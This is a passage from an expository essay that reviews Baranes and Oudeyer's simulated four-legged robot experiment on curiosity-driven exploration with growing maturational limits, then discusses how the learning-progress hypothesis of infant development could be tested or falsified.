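Baranes and Oudeyer (2011), in *The Interaction of Maturational Constraints and Intrinsic Motivations in Active Motor Development*, ran a comparison with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot has 12 joints, and each movement depends on 24 numbers that set the timing and size of each joint's swing. It always starts from the same place, moves for a fixed time, and then records its new position and direction.

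The range of possible goals was more than 25 times as large as the area the robot could reach, so a robot that chose goals at random would pick a reachable one less than 4 per cent of the time. The program scored each attempt by dividing the remaining distance to the goal by the starting distance and making the result negative. A robot that didn't move scored −1, and one that got halfway scored −0.5.

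In this version, the clock advanced when competence had been rising and then began to level off. At those times, each update was:

ψ(t + 1) = ψ(t) + min(m, λ / CP)

Here ψ is the clock, CP is the robot's recent competence progress over all its goals, λ is a constant, and m is the largest step allowed. If progress halves, the clock's step doubles, up to the maximum. The earlier clock sometimes loosened the limits before the robot had mastered the movements they already allowed, so Baranes and Oudeyer designed this one to delay loosening them until it had.

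They compared six ways of exploring over ten experiments of 10,000 movements each, then tested how closely the robots could reach 100 set goals.

| How the robot explores | Growing limits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random movements | None | Largest errors |
| Movements chosen by curiosity | None | Slightly better than random movements |
| Random goals | None | Significantly better than either kind of movement-based exploration by the end |
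| Goals chosen by competence progress | None | Better than random goals |
| Goals chosen by competence progress | On goals | Better still |
| Goals chosen by competence progress | On goals and movements | Smallest errors |

With both kinds of limit, the curious robot made significantly smaller errors than it did without limits (p = 0.0055). The advantage over using limits on goals alone was less certain (p = 0.05). At first, the robot could only set goals close to its starting position, which kept it from wasting thousands of attempts on places it could never reach.

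The best robot also benefited from an earlier robot's experience. To decide where the limits on movement should begin, Baranes and Oudeyer first ran a robot with limits on goals only. They found the value it had used most often for each of the 24 numbers, and made the best robot start near those values.

The table lacks a robot that had growing limits but chose its goals at random, so we can't tell whether the limits need curiosity to be useful. Such a robot would also begin with nearby goals and move on to distant ones, because its limits would exclude distant goals at first. Much of the order could therefore come from a structure the builders supplied, as with the task hierarchy in the tool-use experiments. Baranes and Oudeyer measured how accurately the robots moved and where they went, but not whether they learned skills in a consistent sequence. The experiment is good evidence that growing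 limits can help a curious learner, but it doesn't show how much curiosity adds to the order.

Researchers could make the missing comparison with the growing simulated infant described earlier, if they switched curiosity on and off as well as growth.

### Can the hypothesis fail?

Oudeyer and Smith would treat growth, practice and caregivers as compatible with curiosity. They follow the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb's account of *epigenesis*, in which behaviour develops through interactions between the organism and its surroundings, neither of which contains a complete plan. In their view, an infant's body and caregivers limit what the infant can do at any age, and curiosity helps it choose among the remaining possibilities. What the infant learns changes which activities are possible or interesting next.

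They also regard curiosity as one of several motives, and say it can conflict with others such as hunger or the need for safety. They suggest that children are unusually free to explore because adults protect them for so long, and ask whether a shortage of food or safety would change a child's development by limiting curiosity.

This view is sensible and fits the evidence in this section well, but it also makes the hypothesis easier to protect from contrary evidence. If an infant keeps playing with a toy it has mastered, a defender can say that another motive was stronger. If it ignores something it could learn, a defender can say that its body may not have been ready. Oudeyer uses attractors to explain both why most learners follow a common order and why some depart from it. That explanation fits every outcome unless researchers can predict which learners will depart from the order, or how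 often.

The claim that curiosity contributes something to development is probably too vague to test, but experiments could disprove the more specific claim that infants tend to choose activities in which they are improving and leave them when improvement slows. In the interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), Oudeyer says of this mechanism, "We are not sure it's actually working like this in humans". He adds that his group and others are designing experiments to test it.

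Such experiments would have to change one possible cause while keeping the others as similar as possible. Each explanation predicts a different effect:

| Possible cause | What researchers could change | What should follow if this cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Body growth | The load on the limbs, or physical support | A skill appears or disappears at once, before there is time to learn |
| Practice | How often adults help infants practise | The skill comes earlier, even if infants don't choose to practise it |
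| Available experience | Which objects and events infants encounter | Infants learn first about whatever they encounter most |
| Learning progress | How quickly infants can improve at an activity | Infants move on earlier or later, at the same age and with the same opportunities |

Learning progress would be a less plausible explanation if infants given an easy version of a toy lost interest at the same age as infants given a hard version, as they would if their motivation followed a fixed schedule. It would also be less plausible if infants regularly left activities in which they were still improving quickly for ones in which they were not improving, when both were equally available and adults encouraged neither.

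A harness could further test whether the chance to improve attracts infants to an activity. Suppose it lets them practise stepping months before they could support their own weight, and they get better at it. If they show no more interest in stepping than infants who can't improve, the chance to improve is not enough to attract them.

A simulation could also count against the hypothesis if learners with growing bodies and random goals went through the same sequence as curious ones and divided their time among activities in the same way. Curiosity would then be unnecessary to explain the sequence. Infants might still be curious, but the simulated order would no longer be a reason to think so.

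A single negative result might only mean that the researchers measured progress badly. An infant who bangs a cup every day may be learning to make a louder noise, hit a particular spot, or get their father's attention. Researchers would therefore need to decide before the experiment which kinds of improvement to count, and test whether those measures predict what infants do next. If they could add a new kind of improvement whenever an infant kept repeating an activity, such repetition could never count against the hypothesis.
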